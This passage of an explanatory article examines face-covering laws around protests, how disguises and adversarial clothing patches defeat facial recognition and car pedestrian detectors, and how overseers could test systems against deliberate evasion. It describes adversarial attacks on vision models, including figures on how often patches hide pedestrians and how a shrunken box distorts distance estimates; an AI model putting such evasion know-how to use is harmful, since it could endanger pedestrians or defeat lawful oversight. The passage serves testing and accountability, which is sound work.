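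The ban is on face coverings, the most durable kind of disguise. A patterned shirt leaves the face visible to a police officer, so it may not count as concealing identity, although the factsheet doesn't address such clothes. The offence also applies only around protests, so it doesn't cover a burglar wearing a snood on an ordinary street.

Some police officers want powers to remove face coverings. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reported in August 2026 that the Scottish Police Federation saw "little point" in spending millions of pounds on facial recognition if criminals could cover their faces. Its general secretary, David Kennedy, called for a discussion about stronger powers, with exemptions for religious, cultural, medical and work reasons. Police Scotland had not yet decided whether to adopt the technology. Kennedy also gives critics a reason to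 question the purchase, since he concedes that a cheap mask could defeat the system unless Parliament changes the law.

Modesto, a city in California, has moved in the opposite direction. It had banned face coverings at protests, with a penalty of up to six months in jail, and police arrested five people under the ban at a rally in June 2025. A federal court blocked the ban a year later. In November 2026, the city agreed to drop it, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Modesto Over Mask Ban* (2026). The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation that had sued the city, argued that anonymity protects demonstrators from retaliation and government surveillance. The legal costs were nearly $825,000, according to CBS News' *Modesto moves to repeal controversial protest mask ban after $825,000 legal battle* (2026).

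Government agents sometimes want to hide their faces too. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings or require them to wear visible identification (Associated Press, *Judge rules New York can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*, 2026). Another judge blocked a similar California law earlier that year. The New York ruling makes it harder for the public to identify an agent from a phone video and hold them to account.

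### What overseers could require

The most useful figure for an overseer is the share of wanted people that a system misses, but it depends on how many of them hide:

$$m=(1-e)\,m_0+e\,m_1$$

Here $e$ is the share of wanted people who hide, $m_0$ is the miss rate for those who don't, and $m_1$ is the miss rate for those who do. In the invented example, $m_0$ is 10%, $m_1$ is 100% and $e$ is 50%, so the system misses 55% of wanted people. If the disguises worked only 60% of the time, it would miss 35%. A force that tests its cameras with undisguised officers measures only $m_0$. Since nobody knows $e$, forces should publish $m_0$ and $m_1$ separately.

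The British government's plan requires rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office has also had a new algorithm for searching recordings tested independently, and describes it as highly accurate and without bias. Such tests matter because even rare errors are unfair if they fall mostly on one group. But the November announcement doesn't mention tests with people who try to avoid recognition.

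To measure $m_1$, volunteers would walk past the cameras in disguises that an independent team had designed against a copy of the system, and also in ordinary face coverings and control garments. If 25 people each walk past once and the system misses about half of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. With 100 people, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The team should repeat the test after major software updates.

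Vendors could reasonably object that publishing a successful disguise would help criminals. To avoid this, a regulator could publish the miss rates but share the designs only with the manufacturer. If the rates were also kept secret, police forces could not compare products before buying one.

Civil-liberties groups might not welcome a system that is harder to evade, because it would also identify more protesters. But they could also use the results of evasion tests. If a system misses most people who prepare to evade it, the police have a weaker case for scanning everyone else. If it catches them, the benefit of scanning is larger, but so is the threat to anonymous protest, and the law has to protect protesters' anonymity because disguises no longer can.

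EU rules may eventually require some of this testing. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makers of high-risk systems must guard, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Until a standard covers this kind of testing, police forces and other buyers could write adaptive tests into their contracts, along with the right to retest after an update.

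Human review needs testing as well. Neil Basu, a former head of British counter-terrorism policing, supports live facial recognition partly because a police officer makes the final decision. That check worked for London's few false alerts, but it failed in a US case, according to a writer quoted by Schneier. A police report recorded a stolen number plate as 34 DTM, leaving out the small digits 03 in the middle. Flock's cameras then raised alerts for the writer's car, whose plate was 34 10 DTM, and police arrested the writer. Police were tracking four other cars with similar plates in Minnesota that week.

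Flock responded that the software had found the characters it was asked to find, that police want alerts for partial matches, and that it tries to train officers to compare the full plate. The case suggests that overseers should check the records behind an alert as well as the officer's decision. They should also monitor officers' workload, because an officer who gets 22 false alerts for every correct one may start to approve alerts too quickly or ignore them.

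An overseer could estimate how many people the software fails to detect by having staff count the people in a small random sample of recorded frames and comparing their total with the software's. This wouldn't show how often the software fails to recognize someone on a watchlist. Measuring that still requires volunteers on a test watchlist.

### When the camera is on a car

A pattern that hides someone from a surveillance camera may also hide them from a car, because driver-assistance systems that brake for pedestrians use similar detectors. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, using a stricter rule than most clothing tests do. They counted a pedestrian as hidden only if none of the detector's boxes touched that person. Their patches hid at least one pedestrian in up to 52% of pictures when tested on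 a detector that had not been used to design them.

The 52% figure is the share of pictures in which the detector missed at least one person, not each wearer's chance of disappearing. The researchers digitally added a patch to every person the detector had already found in a picture. If each picture showed five people and the misses were independent, a 14% chance of missing each person would produce about the same result, since $1-0.86^5$ is about 53%. Patches designed on small pictures also tend to work less well on the sharper images used for driving, where pedestrians fill less of the frame, although the researchers' method partly makes up for this.

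Researchers disagree about how dangerous a badly placed box is. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still slow down or stop for a box around someone's upper body. The *AdvReal* researchers emphasise that a car needs to know exactly where a pedestrian is. The answer depends partly on how the car estimates distance. A simple method uses

$$d=\frac{fH}{h},$$

where $H$ is a person's assumed height, $h$ is the height of the box in pixels and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 and $H$ is 1.7 m, a box 100 pixels tall puts the person 17 m away. If a pattern shrinks the box to 50 pixels, the estimate doubles to 34 m. A car that relied on this method alone could brake too late. Radar or another distance sensor could correct the error, but the camera-radar models that Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested relied heavily on the camera.

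Hiding benefits only the wearer, but a crash could hurt both the wearer and others. Makers of patterned clothes should therefore test them, alongside a control garment, on driver-assistance detectors before selling them. Carmakers should include such clothes in their pedestrian tests, because a pedestrian may have bought a shirt for its colours without knowing its effect on cameras. A snood or mask should be much less of a problem for a car because it leaves most of the body visible.
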